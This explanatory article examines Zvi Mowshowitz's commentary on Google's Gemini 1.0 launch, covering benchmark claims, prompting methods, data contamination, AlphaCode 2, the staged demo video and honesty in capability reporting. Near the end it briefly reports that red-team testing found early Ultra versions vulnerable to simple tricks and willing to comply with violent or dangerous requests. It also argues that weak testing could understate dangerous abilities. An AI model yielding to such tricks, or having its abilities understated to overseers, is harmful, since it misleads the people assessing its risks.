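# Zvi Mowshowitz on Google's Gemini launch of December 2023

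## What did Google announce, and what did Zvi write about it?

On 6 December 2023 Google announced Gemini 1.0, a family of AI models intended to compete with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. Google also published a technical report and a demonstration video, and claimed that the largest Gemini model beat the best existing results on 30 of 32 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions that researchers use to compare models. A day later the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz published *Gemini 1.0*, a long commentary on the report, the video and the first reactions.

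Mowshowitz, who signs his posts Zvi, is a former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering. His free newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, is mainly about AI and includes a weekly issue on AI news, which reached number 193 in November 2026 (*AI #193*, 2026). The careers organisation 80,000 Hours introduced him in the podcast episode *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents* as someone who had spent as much time as anyone in the world tracking AI in detail. He considers himself a journalist, but he warns readers that he writes fast, cannot check every fact and often corrects posts after publishing them.

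### Expectations before the launch

Google had talked about Gemini for seven months before anyone outside the company could use it. Chief executive Sundar Pichai named it as the multimodal successor to PaLM 2, Google's language model at the time, at its developer conference in May 2023, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Google Adds AI Inside and Out*. A multimodal model can take in several kinds of data, such as text, images, audio and video.

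At the end of August, the chip industry analysts Dylan Patel and Daniel Nishball (2023) sharply raised expectations when they predicted, in *Google Gemini Eats The World*, that Google would use five times GPT-4's pre-training computation by the end of the year and could reach twenty times by the end of 2024. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large amount of data. More computation at this stage has generally produced more capable models, so the forecast implied that Gemini would be clearly better than GPT-4.

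In *AI #27*, the weekly issue of 31 August, Mowshowitz (2023) wrote that by all reports Gemini looked "substantially superior to GPT-4" and that he expected Google to release it in December. Users of Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, put the chance of a release in 2023 at 82%, and the chance that Gemini would be better than GPT-4 on release at about the same. The fivefold computing forecast did not alarm Mowshowitz. He responded "that's it?" because he had assumed that a company with Google's resources would move at least that fast, and he described the expected advance as a return to normality. He also mentioned that he had long held more Google stock than a neutral investor would.

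At the start of December, GPT-4 still had no equal. OpenAI had just been through a crisis in which its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November and he returned within five days. On 3 December, The Decoder's *Google to demonstrate GPT-4 competitor Gemini this week* (2023) relayed a report by the news site The Information that Pichai had personally moved Gemini's launch events to January because the model did not handle some non-English queries reliably. 9to5Google's *Google delays Gemini launch from next week to January* gave the same reason. The Decoder then updated its story to say that Google would show the model that same week after all.

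### The three models

Pichai and Hassabis (2023) announced the Gemini family of models in *Introducing Gemini*. Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Most of the technical detail comes from the launch report, *Gemini*, by Google's Gemini Team (2023).

| Model | Parameters | Intended use | First public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra | Undisclosed | Highly complex tasks | Promised for early 2024 |
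| Pro | Undisclosed | A wide range of tasks, at lower cost and with less delay | 6 December 2023, in the Bard chatbot |
| Nano | 1.8 billion (Nano 1) and 3.25 billion (Nano 2) | Tasks on a phone, without a data centre | 6 December 2023, on the Pixel 8 Pro |

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that are set during training and together determine its output. A model with more parameters can usually learn more, but it needs more memory and more computation for every answer. Google stored each Nano parameter in 4 bits, so Nano 1 takes up about 0.9 gigabytes and Nano 2 about 1.6, small enough to fit on a phone.

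Google made the Nano models by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. An ordinary language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. In distillation, the small model typically learns from the probabilities the larger model assigned to the alternatives as well as from the correct token. Each example therefore carries more information, and the small model can perform better than its size would suggest.

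All the models accept up to 32,768 tokens at once, roughly 24,000 English words. To check that Ultra could use the full length, the Gemini Team placed pairs of keys and values at the start of a long text, added filler, and asked for the value for a particular key. Ultra gave the right value 98% of the time. Zvi found the limit "a bit low". OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo already accepted 128,000 tokens, and Claude 2.1, from the AI company Anthropic, accepted 200,000.

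Google put the most emphasis on Gemini being "natively multimodal". According to Pichai and Hassabis, developers had until then usually trained separate components for text, images and sound and then stitched them together. Google instead trained Gemini on the different kinds of data together from the start. Text, images and audio can alternate within a single input, and the model can produce images as well as text. Gemini takes in video as a sequence of still frames; for the video benchmarks, the team used 16 evenly spaced frames from each clip. Gemini receives sound as features from Google's existing Universal Speech Model, not as a raw recording, so the word "natively" needs some qualification there.

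Very little of this was available to the public in December. On launch day, Google switched Bard to a version of Pro, in English, in more than 170 countries and territories. ETCentric's *Google Announces the Launch of Gemini, Its Largest AI Model* (2023) noted that Bard could not yet use Gemini to analyse images or sound. Nano summarised recordings and suggested replies to messages on one model of phone. Developers got access to Pro on 13 December. Only selected customers, partners and safety experts got Ultra while Google finished its safety checks and further training. Google planned to offer Ultra to consumers early in 2024 through a new service, Bard Advanced.

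The strongest claims in the announcement, including the record score on the exam benchmark MMLU, were about Ultra, which outsiders could not yet test. Casey Newton, who interviewed Pichai and Hassabis for Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini*, judged that Pro was Google's answer to GPT-3.5, the older model behind the free version of ChatGPT, and that Ultra was the real competitor to OpenAI's best model. Twelve days after the launch, Timothy B. Lee made the same comparison in Understanding AI's *Google Gemini and the future of large language models*. Lee also complained that Google had kept the most interesting details to itself. The architecture section of its 62-page document was four paragraphs long.

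### Zvi's two posts of 7 December

Zvi split his coverage in two. *Gemini 1.0* is a close reading, and in much of it he quotes a passage or reproduces a chart from the technical report and comments underneath, often in a single sarcastic line. He covers the model sizes, the benchmark tables, speech recognition, a programming system named AlphaCode 2, the training hardware and Google's account of its safety work this way. He then turns to Bard and to what investors, researchers and other commentators had posted about the launch, and he ends with Google's prospects against OpenAI. In a notice near the top, he says he revised the post once he understood how misleading the demonstration video was.

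Mowshowitz's *AI #41* (2023), his regular weekly issue, calls Gemini the biggest news of the week and refers readers to the other post for details. It repeats the warning that only Pro was rolling out and that the model that could rival GPT-4 was not yet available. The rest of the issue covers other news, including the aftermath of the OpenAI crisis, security problems in Amazon's new chatbot Q, and an experiment in which ChatGPT wrote longer answers when users offered it a tip.

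*AI #41* also includes a point about Gemini that is not in the longer post. Google had trained the model in parallel across several "pods", each a cluster of 4,096 of its own AI chips, called TPUs. Zvi thought this raised "troubling governance questions" for anyone who hoped to supervise such training. He did not elaborate, but the Gemini Team had linked pods in more than one data centre to train Ultra, and an inspector looking for a single enormous site could miss a training run spread over several.

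Zvi agreed with Google's division of Gemini into three sizes. He wrote in *Gemini 1.0* that there are "mostly, exactly these three types of tasks", and that the tasks for Nano are completely different from the rest. He gave no argument, but the technical report has relevant figures. Nano 2 reached 90% and 91% of Pro's score on two tests where the answer is in a passage the model has just read, but 56% on factual questions it had to answer from memory and 45% on short programming problems. A model with these scores can summarise a recording or suggest a reply, which is what Google used it for, but is a poor choice for writing code.

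It is harder to argue that Pro and Ultra differ in kind. Google described Pro in terms of cost and speed, and people used both sorts of model for questions, drafts and code. Users would want Ultra for hard problems and the cheaper Pro for easy ones, but there is no obvious point where one type of task becomes the other.

### How large were Pro and Ultra?

Google published parameter counts for Nano only, but Zvi thought it had revealed more than it intended. A bar chart in the technical report compares Nano 1, Nano 2, Pro and Ultra on six abilities, including reasoning, summarisation and mathematics, using more than 50 benchmarks. Since the Nano models' sizes were public, Zvi called the chart "a massive hint" about the sizes of the other two, "given how scaling laws work", though he did not estimate them. Scaling laws are measured relationships between a model's size, the amount of its training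 data and its error in predicting text.

A reader on LessWrong, a discussion forum where Zvi also posts, did. The comment, which stands below the text of *Gemini 1.0*, treats the score as a straight line against the logarithm of the parameter count, so that every doubling in size adds the same amount to the score. The steps are these:

1. From Nano 1 to Nano 2 the parameter count rises from 1.8 to 3.25 billion, which is nearly a doubling. The average rise in the bars between them is therefore the value of one doubling.
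2. From Nano 2 to Pro the bars rise about twice as far. That makes two doublings, and 3.25 billion × 2² = 13 billion parameters for Pro.
3. From Pro to Ultra they rise by about one step more, which gives 26 billion for Ultra.

With the exact ratio of 1.81 in place of 2, the results are smaller still, about 11 and 19 billion.

The commenter did not believe the answer, because training a model of 26 billion parameters would not keep a large share of Google's newest chips busy for months, and nobody would give the name "Nano" to a model an eighth the size of the biggest one. Rough arithmetic supports the point about the chips. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. Google chose the amount of data for its largest models using a method that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, which recommends around 20 tokens per parameter. A model of 26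 billion parameters would therefore need about 8 × 10²² operations. The hardware figures that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, gave at the launch, and that Zvi quoted in *AI #41*, imply that one pod of the chips used for Ultra can perform about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Even at half that speed, just one of the many pods Google used would finish the training in under two days.

So the method must be wrong, and most of the explanation is in the technical report. The four models were trained differently. The Gemini Team trained the smaller models on "significantly more tokens" than the Hoffmann method would prescribe, because a small model trained on more data gives better answers without needing more compute to run. Distillation improved the Nano models further. Both measures raise a model's score without adding parameters. They narrow the gap between Nano 2 and Pro on the chart,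 so anyone who reads the gap as a difference in size will underestimate the size of Pro.

A second commenter asked how scaling laws, which describe prediction error, could predict scores on "fuzzy benchmarks" at all. In the report's detailed results, Nano 1 scored 13.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems, Nano 2 scored 22.8% and Pro scored 32.6%. The gap between Nano 2 and Pro is barely larger than the gap between the two Nano models, so the first commenter's method would give Pro about 6 billion parameters. On the short programming problems, the Nano models scored 20.0% and 27.2% and Pro scored about 60%, which would give Pro about 50 billion parameters. The method is not measuring size, since its estimate changes eightfold with the choice of test.

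The chart's scale adds to the problem. Google divided every score by Pro's score, so Pro is always at 1. This does not affect the calculation for a single test, because all the steps change in the same proportion. But when one bar combines many tests, the tests on which Pro did badly count for more. Readers also cannot see the original scores, so they cannot tell where Pro was already close to full marks and Ultra had little room to improve.

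The commenter suspected that Google had chosen the tests or distorted the scale to make Nano look better, probably to impress people buying Pixel phones. That is possible, but nothing in the report establishes it, and the differences in training that Google described are enough to make the calculation unreliable.

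## Did Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4?

Google's main evidence that it had overtaken OpenAI was the 30 benchmark records it claimed for Ultra. The most important was a score of 90.04% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that was the most quoted test of language models in 2023. OpenAI had reported 86.4% for GPT-4, and the accepted figure for human experts was 89.8%. Pichai and Hassabis therefore presented Ultra as the first model to outperform human experts on it.

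Zvi was amused that "above 90%" meant 90.04%. "I mean, what a coincidence, that is not suspicious at all," he wrote. He had no evidence beyond the number itself, but the margin is thin, since 0.04 points is roughly six of MMLU's about 14,000 test questions. On a fresh set of similar questions, chance alone could move the score by half a point either way, which is more than Ultra's lead over the experts.

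The expert figure is also an estimate, since no group of experts sat the whole test. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who created MMLU, used top candidates' results on real exams where they could find them and made educated guesses elsewhere. Hassabis claimed more than an average score can support when he said, in a remark quoted in the LessWrong thread *google gemini announced* (2023), that Gemini matched the best human experts in each of the 50 subject areas Google had tested. One commenter there asked whether such tests mostly reward remembering known facts, since Gemini was surely not as good as the best mathematicians at solving open problems.

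### How Google got to 90%

Ultra did not score 90% by answering each question once. The Gemini Team used a new method, uncertainty-routed chain of thought. Chain of thought means prompting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A model picks its words partly at random, so repeated attempts at one question can end in different answers, and the method uses the amount of disagreement as a sign of how uncertain the model is:

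1. The model reasons through the question 32 times and gives 32 answers.
2. A program finds the most common answer.
3. If enough of the attempts agree on it, that answer is final.
4. If too few agree, the program ignores all 32 and uses the greedy answer, which is the single answer the model rates most likely when it does not write out any reasoning.

The team chose the level of agreement separately for each model, using a set of questions kept apart from the test.

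Suppose the threshold is 20 out of 32. On a chemistry question, 26 attempts end in B, four in C and two in D. B passes the threshold, so it is the final answer. On a law question, 13 attempts end in A, 11 in C and eight in D. A is the most common answer but falls short of 20, so the program uses the greedy answer, which might be C. If C is correct, the method gets a question right that a simple majority vote would have missed.

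In an appendix, the Gemini Team compared this method with simpler ones for both models. The table adds the scores for 5-shot testing, in which the model sees five solved examples before each question. This was the usual way to report MMLU results at the time.

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% (reported by OpenAI) |
| Greedy answer | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Majority of 32 reasoned answers | 85.0% | 87.3% |
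| Uncertainty-routed chain of thought | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Zvi objected that Ultra had a worse baseline than GPT-4 and won only because it gained more from the elaborate procedure. The table supports this, since Ultra trails on three of the four lines and leads only with the method Google had devised. How far it trails depends on whose measurement of GPT-4 one uses. The 5-shot gap is 2.7 points, but the two models nearly tie in Google's own greedy test.

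The appendix also shows where Ultra's gain came from. Routing gives a different result from greedy answering only on questions where the attempts agreed, so written reasoning on those questions accounts for the rise from 84.0% to 90.0%. Routing differs from majority voting only where the attempts disagreed. Reasoning at length made Ultra's answers worse on those questions, and using its greedy answers instead added five points to its score on the whole exam. GPT-4 gained about three points from reasoning and had no such loss to avoid, so Google's method corrected a weakness in Ultra that GPT-4 did not have.

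The 90% was still a real result. Google ran GPT-4 through the same procedure, with a threshold tuned for GPT-4, and Ultra won by 2.7 points. Someone willing to pay for more than 30 answers to every question had a reason to prefer it. The problem was the publicity. A later version of Google's Gemini page still sets Ultra's 90.0% beside GPT-4's 5-shot 86.4%, and explains only in a footnote that the prompting techniques differ. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, The Batch, objected to the comparison in *Google's Answer to GPT-4, Europe's Restrictions on AI, Open Source's New Champion*, although it mistakenly described the 32 attempts as 32 examples. Zvi took this kind of presentation as a sign of Google's attitude to safety as well.

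### GPT-4 with better prompts

Zvi mentioned a second catch, with a question mark, that GPT-4 could apparently reach 89% "with creative prompting". He was probably referring to Medprompt, a technique that Microsoft researchers had introduced the month before in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023). Medprompt finds solved examples similar to the question and has the model write its own reasoning for them. It then asks the question several times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and takes the most common answer. The researchers designed it for medical exams, and with it GPT-4 scored above 90% on a set of US medical licensing questions and beat models that Google had trained specially for medicine.

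On 12 December, five days after Zvi's post, Microsoft applied the technique to the whole of MMLU in *Steering at the Frontier* (2023). GPT-4 scored 89.1% with five calls to the model per question and 89.56% with 20. Microsoft then added a simpler prompt and a rule for combining the two sets of answers, based partly on GPT-4's confidence in each. This version, Medprompt+, scored 90.10%, which Microsoft announced as a new record. It beat Ultra by 0.06 percentage points, or about eight questions.

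Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and had as much at stake in the result as Google had in its own. Outsiders could not yet repeat the record run, because it needed confidence scores that OpenAI did not make public at the time. But the work had taken "just a couple of days", and it shows that the order of the two models at the top of MMLU meant little, since each company could take first place by working on the prompt. The Decoder's *Microsoft puts GPT-4 ahead of Gemini Ultra again, using Google's own tricks* concluded that the models were on par and that the small differences served mainly as publicity.

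### "4.03 GPTs"

To see past any single test, Zvi placed Ultra on a scale of GPT versions. He took the eight text benchmarks for which Google's table also had a score for GPT-3.5 and averaged them for each model. GPT-3.5 came to 61, GPT-4 to 79.05 and Ultra to 80.1. The 18 points between the OpenAI models count as half a GPT, the distance from 3.5 to 4, so Ultra's lead of about one point is worth 0.03:

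4 + 0.5 × (80.1 − 79.05) / (79.05 − 61) ≈ 4.03

The disputed MMLU score barely affects this. The table below repeats the calculation twice, first with 5-shot MMLU scores for both models, then with Google's MMLU scores but without HellaSwag, the only one of the eight tests on which Ultra lost to GPT-4.

| Scores used | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Ultra | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zvi's eight benchmarks | 61.0 | 79.05 | 80.1 | 4.03 |
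| The same, with 5-shot MMLU | 61.0 | 78.9 | 79.3 | 4.01 |
| Zvi's benchmarks without HellaSwag | 57.5 | 76.7 | 79.0 | 4.06 |

Zvi raised his own estimate to 4.1. He reasoned that an extra point is worth more when a score is already high, because fewer errors remain, and he assumed that Google had not selected the benchmarks for their results. That assumption is generous, given that he had just made fun of the 90.04% figure.

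An average like this counts a point on a hard mathematics test the same as a point on a common-sense quiz, and it is affected by every difference in how the two models were tested. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Ultra's 94.4% comes from the majority answer across 32 attempts, while the table lists GPT-4's 92.0% as a 5-shot result after extra training. The average also doesn't measure whether people find a model's answers useful. Google had asked human raters to compare Pro with its older model PaLM 2, and they preferred Pro for creative writing 65% of the time. Zvi found it "kind of weird" that there was no such comparison between Ultra and GPT-4.

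A commenter in *google gemini announced* suggested a stricter comparison, limited to the five text benchmarks on which Google itself had tested GPT-4 in November 2023. Ultra's average lead on those five is about one point. More than half of that comes from MMLU, and Ultra's average lead on the other four is 0.6 points.

OpenAI had also improved GPT-4 since March, but several of the scores in Google's table were the ones OpenAI published at the original release. Replacing the older GPT-4 results in Zvi's calculation with Microsoft's from December raises GPT-4 to about 4.18 on his scale. Some of that increase comes from Microsoft's choice of prompts. Still, it is consistent with Zvi's expectation that the newer GPT-4 Turbo would remain the best model for practical work with text. Outsiders could not check that expectation until Google released Ultra in February 2024.

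### HellaSwag and leaked test data

HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a short passage. Ultra scored 87.8% and GPT-4 95.3%, both after being given ten solved examples. The Gemini Team suggested data contamination as an explanation. This occurs when test material gets into a model's training data. The model can then score well through memorization, and the result overstates its ability.

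To show how much this could matter, the team trained Ultra for another hundred steps, a tiny amount, on website extracts that correspond to HellaSwag's training questions. Its score rose to 96.0% when it was given one solved example, against 92.3% for GPT-4 in the same setting. Zvi read this as a strong hint that GPT-4 owed its score to contamination. The experiment shows only that a little exposure to the right web pages lifted Ultra's score. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training data, so nobody outside the company could tell whether GPT-4 had seen those pages.

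Zvi added that Ultra's result was disappointing even if Google was right. The other scores in the table give his view some support, since Ultra was only one point ahead of PaLM 2 and slightly behind Inflection-2, a model from a much smaller company. Those models may also have been trained on the same pages. The Gemini Team did at least publish the unflattering number, and withheld results on another benchmark, LAMBADA, after finding leaked data.

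### Programming

Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee whom Zvi quoted, said the MMLU result seemed "a bit fake / unfair terms" to him. But he thought the HumanEval scores were a real improvement and said that, in his experience, the test matched practical programming fairly well. HumanEval tests whether a model can write short Python functions from descriptions. Ultra solved 74.4% of the problems, compared with the 67.0% OpenAI had reported for GPT-4.

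Roon was right about MMLU, but the HumanEval lead is less solid than he thought. Researchers had been using the problems since 2021, so solutions could easily have ended up in training data. Google had therefore written a similar test, Natural2Code, from material that was not on the web, and Ultra led GPT-4 on it by only 74.9% to 73.9%. Six days after the launch, Microsoft reported that GPT-4 scored 87.8% on HumanEval with a simple prompt and no examples, so Ultra had no advantage over the version of GPT-4 that customers could use in December, even if it had one over the March version.

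Google's other programming result came from AlphaCode 2, a system for competitive programming, in which contestants solve difficult puzzles against the clock. It used Pro, not Ultra, and the AlphaCode Team described it in *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023). For each problem, specially trained versions of Pro write up to a million programs. The system runs them on the example that comes with the problem and discards about 95%, mostly because they give the wrong output. It groups the remaining 50,000 or so by how they behave on new inputs, keeps the ten largest groups, and uses another version of Pro to choose the most promising program from each. It then submits these one at a time until one is correct or all ten have failed.

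AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 problems from past contests on the website Codeforces, compared with 25% for the first AlphaCode, and the team estimated that it would have beaten 85% of the entrants. Critics on LessWrong suspected that this estimate was too high, because human contestants lose points for wrong submissions and AlphaCode 2 apparently did not. Chilli, a Codeforces user, found the system's accounts on the site, rescored its submissions by hand with the penalties included, and got a rating of about 1,650, roughly consistent with Google's estimate.

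Chilli questioned the choice of contests. Eleven of the twelve belonged to the easier Division 2, and in one of them the organisers announced halfway through that the results would not count, which probably led many people to stop trying. AlphaCode 2's filtering also depended heavily on good examples, and no run solved one fairly easy problem despite many attempts. The system was a large advance on its predecessor, but the team admitted that it was too expensive to run at scale. Google gave no result for GPT-4 with a comparable search, so AlphaCode 2's results don't show which company had the better model.

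### Images, video and speech

Ultra's clearest lead over GPT-4 was in understanding images. It beat GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures, by 0.6 to 5.2 points on all eight image tests for which the Gemini Team listed scores for both. Roon called Gemini the "global high watermark on multimodal ability", and Zvi thought some of the gains might be interesting if they were representative. Google stretched one comparison by claiming a lead of more than five points on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, based on a majority vote over 32 answers from Ultra and a single answer from GPT-4V. With one answer each, the lead was 2.6 points.

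The total of 30 records in 32 tests also looks less impressive in detail. On two of the nine image tests, an older Google model had scored higher after special training for the task, and the Gemini Team excluded it as an unequal comparison. For one of the six video tests, the team listed no earlier result. The summary credits Ultra with five speech records that belong to Pro, since the team had not yet tested Ultra on audio.

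The improvement that impressed Zvi was in speech recognition. Word error rate is the number of mistakes per hundred words of the correct transcript. On English YouTube videos, Pro had an error rate of 4.9% and OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper 6.5%. In a talk of 1,500 words, that means about 74 mistakes instead of 98. Zvi wrote that users would "absolutely notice" drops in error rate like those in Google's table. He was also pleased that the phone model Nano 1 beat Whisper on the same videos, with an error rate of 5.5%.

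The most dramatic figure in the table comes from FLEURS, a test in 62 languages, where Pro's error rate was 7.6% and Whisper's was 17.6%. But Google had trained Pro on FLEURS's own training recordings. Without them, Pro's error rate was 15.8%, still better than Whisper's but worse than the 11.8% of Google's older Universal Speech Model.

### What became of MMLU

In *Gemini 1.0*, Zvi wondered when users could switch on something like Google's 32-sample reasoning in an ordinary chatbot. OpenAI instead trained a model, o1-preview, to reason at length before answering, and released it in September 2024. *From Medprompt to o1*, a later Microsoft study of medical questions, found that o1-preview without special prompting largely outperformed GPT-4 with Medprompt. Giving o1 solved examples made its answers worse, so 5-shot testing was no longer a neutral baseline for such models.

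MMLU also left less room for improvement than the scores suggest, because some of its questions were flawed. In 2024 Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues estimated that about 6.5% of the questions contained errors, such as a wrong official answer or more than one correct option. Near the top of the scale, a higher score can just mean that a model's answers match more of the errors in the answer key. By 2025 leading models from several companies were scoring around 90% with ordinary prompts, and their developers had turned to harder exams and practical tasks to compare them. In 2026 an MMLU score is little help in choosing between the best models.

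## Was the demo video faked, and what did Google's candour tell Zvi about safety?

Google wrote its benchmark tables for specialists and released a six-minute video for the wider public, "Hands-on with Gemini: Interacting with multimodal AI", which had a million views within about a day. Most of it is a split screen, with filmed objects and gestures on the left and Gemini's replies on the right, while a person and a synthetic voice appear to hold a conversation. The voice follows a drawing from squiggle to finished duck, says that blue is an unrealistic colour for a duck, and exclaims "What the quack!" at a blue toy duck. Later it tracks a ball under moving cups, recognises a game from hand gestures and corrects the order of three planets.

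In the demo video, Gemini appears to be watching through a camera and listening. Pixel Envy's *Google's Tricky Gemini Demo* quotes two hints from Google that this was not quite so. The video's opening text mentions "showing it a series of images", and the YouTube description says that "latency has been reduced and Gemini outputs have been shortened for brevity". A careful viewer would have learned that the real Gemini was slower and wordier, but not that it had been asked different questions from the ones in the video.

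### What Google gave the model

Chen (2023), a creative director at Google, published many of the real prompts on launch day in *How it's Made*, a guide for developers.

In the video, a hand silently makes a few gestures and the voice announces, without any hint, that the game is rock, paper, scissors. Chen first gave Gemini the photographs one at a time. It described the open hand correctly and took the two extended fingers for the number two, but its answer for the fist was "A person knocking on a wooden door." That mistake is understandable, since a still photograph doesn't show movement. Gemini named the game only when Chen put all three photographs into one prompt, asked what was going on and added "Hint: it's a game."

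In the planets example, someone lays out drawings of the sun, Saturn and Earth and asks whether the order is correct. The written prompt also included the sentence "Consider the distance from the sun and explain your reasoning." Without that sentence, the question has no single answer, because sun, Saturn, Earth is the correct order by size.

The cups needed the most preparation. Chen numbered the three positions and wrote down where the ball was as "empty, empty, ball". The prompt then included two solved examples, each with pictures of the cups moving, the numbers of the two swapped cups, and the ball's new position. Given pictures of a third swap, Gemini correctly wrote that cups 1 and 3 had changed places and that the ball was back in position 3. With this notation, Gemini had to identify two cups and update a line of text rather than follow a hidden ball through a film. Three cups allow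 only three swaps, and the examples had shown the other two, so one success is weak evidence that Gemini could read the pictures. Chen admitted that a swap of two empty cups sometimes confused it.

In the demo, people chose the frames and wrote text telling Gemini what to look for. Those hints matter more than the use of still images, because a real video would also have reached Gemini as a series of frames.

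### The press and Google's defence

Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson was the first to report the difference. A Google spokesperson told her that the company made the video by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text", and that the voice was reading out prompts. Olson called the video "a feat in spin" in *Google's Gemini Is Impressive But OpenAI Still Leads This Race* (2023). TechCrunch followed on 7 December with an article headlined "Google's best Gemini demo was faked", which compared the scenes with Chen's prompts. A Google spokesperson asked the writer to change "faked", but the writer kept it.

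Google could fairly answer that it had published the prompts before anyone complained, and that the video's description linked to them. TechCrunch acknowledged the link but noted that viewers had to click "more" to find it. Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's two leaders, wrote on 7 December that all the prompts and outputs were real, "shortened for brevity", and that the video showed what products built with Gemini "could look like". He also posted a recording of the model at work, which shows a prior instruction, a still image, a typed question and a wait of four to five seconds, according to Android Authority's *Google's Gemini AI is impressive, but that viral demo isn't completely real* (2023). Gemini solved the planets puzzle there without the hint about distance, although it had been instructed that it was an expert on planets and should consider the sequence of the objects.

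Four days later Sissie Hsiao, the vice president in charge of Bard, went further on stage at a Fortune conference, saying that the video "is completely real" and that Google had only shortened parts of it (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*).

The claim about the outputs holds up. TechCrunch accepted that Gemini had produced the replies, and nobody has shown otherwise for the scenes with published prompts. The claim about the prompts does not hold up, because Google's cuts removed the information that made the tasks manageable. "Completely real" is also wrong, since the video shows a spoken, real-time conversation that never took place. Vinyals's "could look like" describes the video accurately, but Windows Central's *Fake Gemini hands-on video shows Google's sleight of hand* objected that this is not what people understand by "hands-on".

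TechCrunch was right that the video was staged, but it was a little careless in writing that Google had to train the model for the cup task. Chen only put solved examples into the prompt, which does not change the model. The article's doubts about the duck scene were better founded, since Chen had given no prompts for it. An executive at Google DeepMind told Bloomberg that the duck drawing was still at the research stage, according to The Decoder's *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo* (2023). The same article relays reports that Google employees criticised and joked about the video. The Decoder's word, "staged", fits the evidence better than "faked", because the video presented genuine replies as part of a conversation that did not happen as shown.

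In *Gemini Multimodal Launch*, an undated portfolio page, one of the people who made the video concedes that viewers could not tell that the spoken prompts were abridged, and writes of being "EXTREMELY glad" of the criticism. Google later unlisted the video, so only people with the link can watch it, according to an update to Bouchard's (2023) forum post *Google DeepMind releases Gemini*, which had originally recommended the video.

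### Zvi's correction

Zvi at first doubted that Google had faked the demo video. His original wording is gone from *Gemini 1.0*, but a comment below the post shows roughly what it was. A reader asked what he meant by saying that the demo wasn't faked, and explained that Google had given Gemini stills and text and assembled the video afterwards. After rereading the post, the reader concluded that Zvi had seen both the accusation and Google's published prompts but still doubted the accusation, "because why would google do that?" Zvi apparently replied that if the reader was right, the video was more fake than he had realised.

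He then rewrote the passage to answer the question "Was this faked?" with "EDIT: Yes. Just yes. Shame on Google on several levels." He also added the notice near the top. The Nonlinear Library, a podcast that reads forum posts aloud, distributed a text of *Gemini 1.0* dated 7 December that already includes this notice, which suggests he made the change quickly. He left in a comment by Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that the video might be "cherry picked, but not faked", so readers can still see that other well-informed people made the same mistake.

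The correction changed Zvi's opinion of Google's integrity but hardly affected his opinion of Gemini. He wrote that even when he thought the video was real, his main impression was "big lame dad energy", and he was "kind of bored". Amjad Masad, who runs the programming company Replit, had said that what the video showed fundamentally changed how people work with computers. Zvi asked whether it would do so even if the video were real. He already expected AI models to do the impressive parts, and he was unimpressed by what was new to him. He admitted that he was probably underrating it, because a smooth version for ordinary users would leave "a lot to explore".

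Google came closer to that version in May 2024, when visitors to its developer conference tried a prototype called Project Astra. According to Google's *I tried 8 of our newest AI products and updates*, Astra could understand conversational speech and a live video feed at the same time. So Zvi was right to treat the ability as coming anyway. But whether Google already had it was still news in December 2023, and the video misled people about that.

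### Honesty as a sign of safety

Zvi makes his argument about safety in only a few sentences of *Gemini 1.0*. He treats Google DeepMind's honesty about its models' abilities and its approach to benchmarks as "an important sign for their commitment to safety", and he saw "some worrying signs" that the company was willing to go quite far in twisting its reporting. The safety precautions themselves did not bother him much either way. He did not expressly extend his argument about benchmarks and capability reporting to the video, though his "Shame on Google" would fit the video well.

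He doesn't explain why one kind of honesty should predict the other, but there is a plausible reason. Outsiders learn about a model's dangerous abilities mainly from the company that built it, and the test results depend on how hard the testers try. Ultra's MMLU score ranged from 84% to 90% depending on how Google prompted it. A company that looks for the highest-scoring method to impress customers could also settle for a weak method to make a dangerous ability look small, and outsiders wouldn't be able to tell.

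The argument is weaker if different people are responsible for the two kinds of reporting. JWS, a commenter on Bouchard's post, called the technical report more of a "fancy press-release" than an honest technical document, but did not doubt the researchers' integrity. JWS thought they were losing an internal struggle with Google's marketing department. The report gives this reading some support, since its main results table includes the lower 5-shot score that critics used against the MMLU claim. But this is only partly reassuring, because if marketing can decide how a company presents its benchmark results, it may also have a say in how safety results are presented.

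Zvi wanted companies to be honest about what their models can do, but was happy for them to be secretive about how to build one. He wrote that Google "wisely says little" about its training data, and in 2024 he was again pleased that it kept its training methods secret.

### Holding Ultra back

Zvi thought the biggest safety precaution was releasing Pro while holding back Ultra, which Google was "not even calling a safety precaution". Millions of people would try a model too weak to do much harm, and Google could use what it learned to prepare the stronger one.

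Google did give safety as a reason for delaying Ultra. Pichai and Hassabis wrote that the company was still completing "extensive trust and safety checks" on the model, including attacks by trusted outside testers. They did not say that the public release of Pro was part of the testing, which was the other half of Zvi's point. A public trial of Pro would show Google how people misuse a chatbot and which of its defences fail, but it could not reveal a dangerous ability that only Ultra had, so Google also needed to test Ultra directly.

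Google used the delay for safety testing. An expanded version of the *Gemini* report describes how Google's own specialists attacked a December 2023 version of Ultra and how independent groups ran tests for several weeks. Early versions had been vulnerable to simple tricks and had complied with requests involving violence, self-harm and dangerous substances, and Google used these findings to strengthen later versions. When Ultra became available in February 2024, Hsiao (2024) repeated in *Bard becomes Gemini* that Google had completed the safety checks first.

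### Did Google test only for everyday harms?

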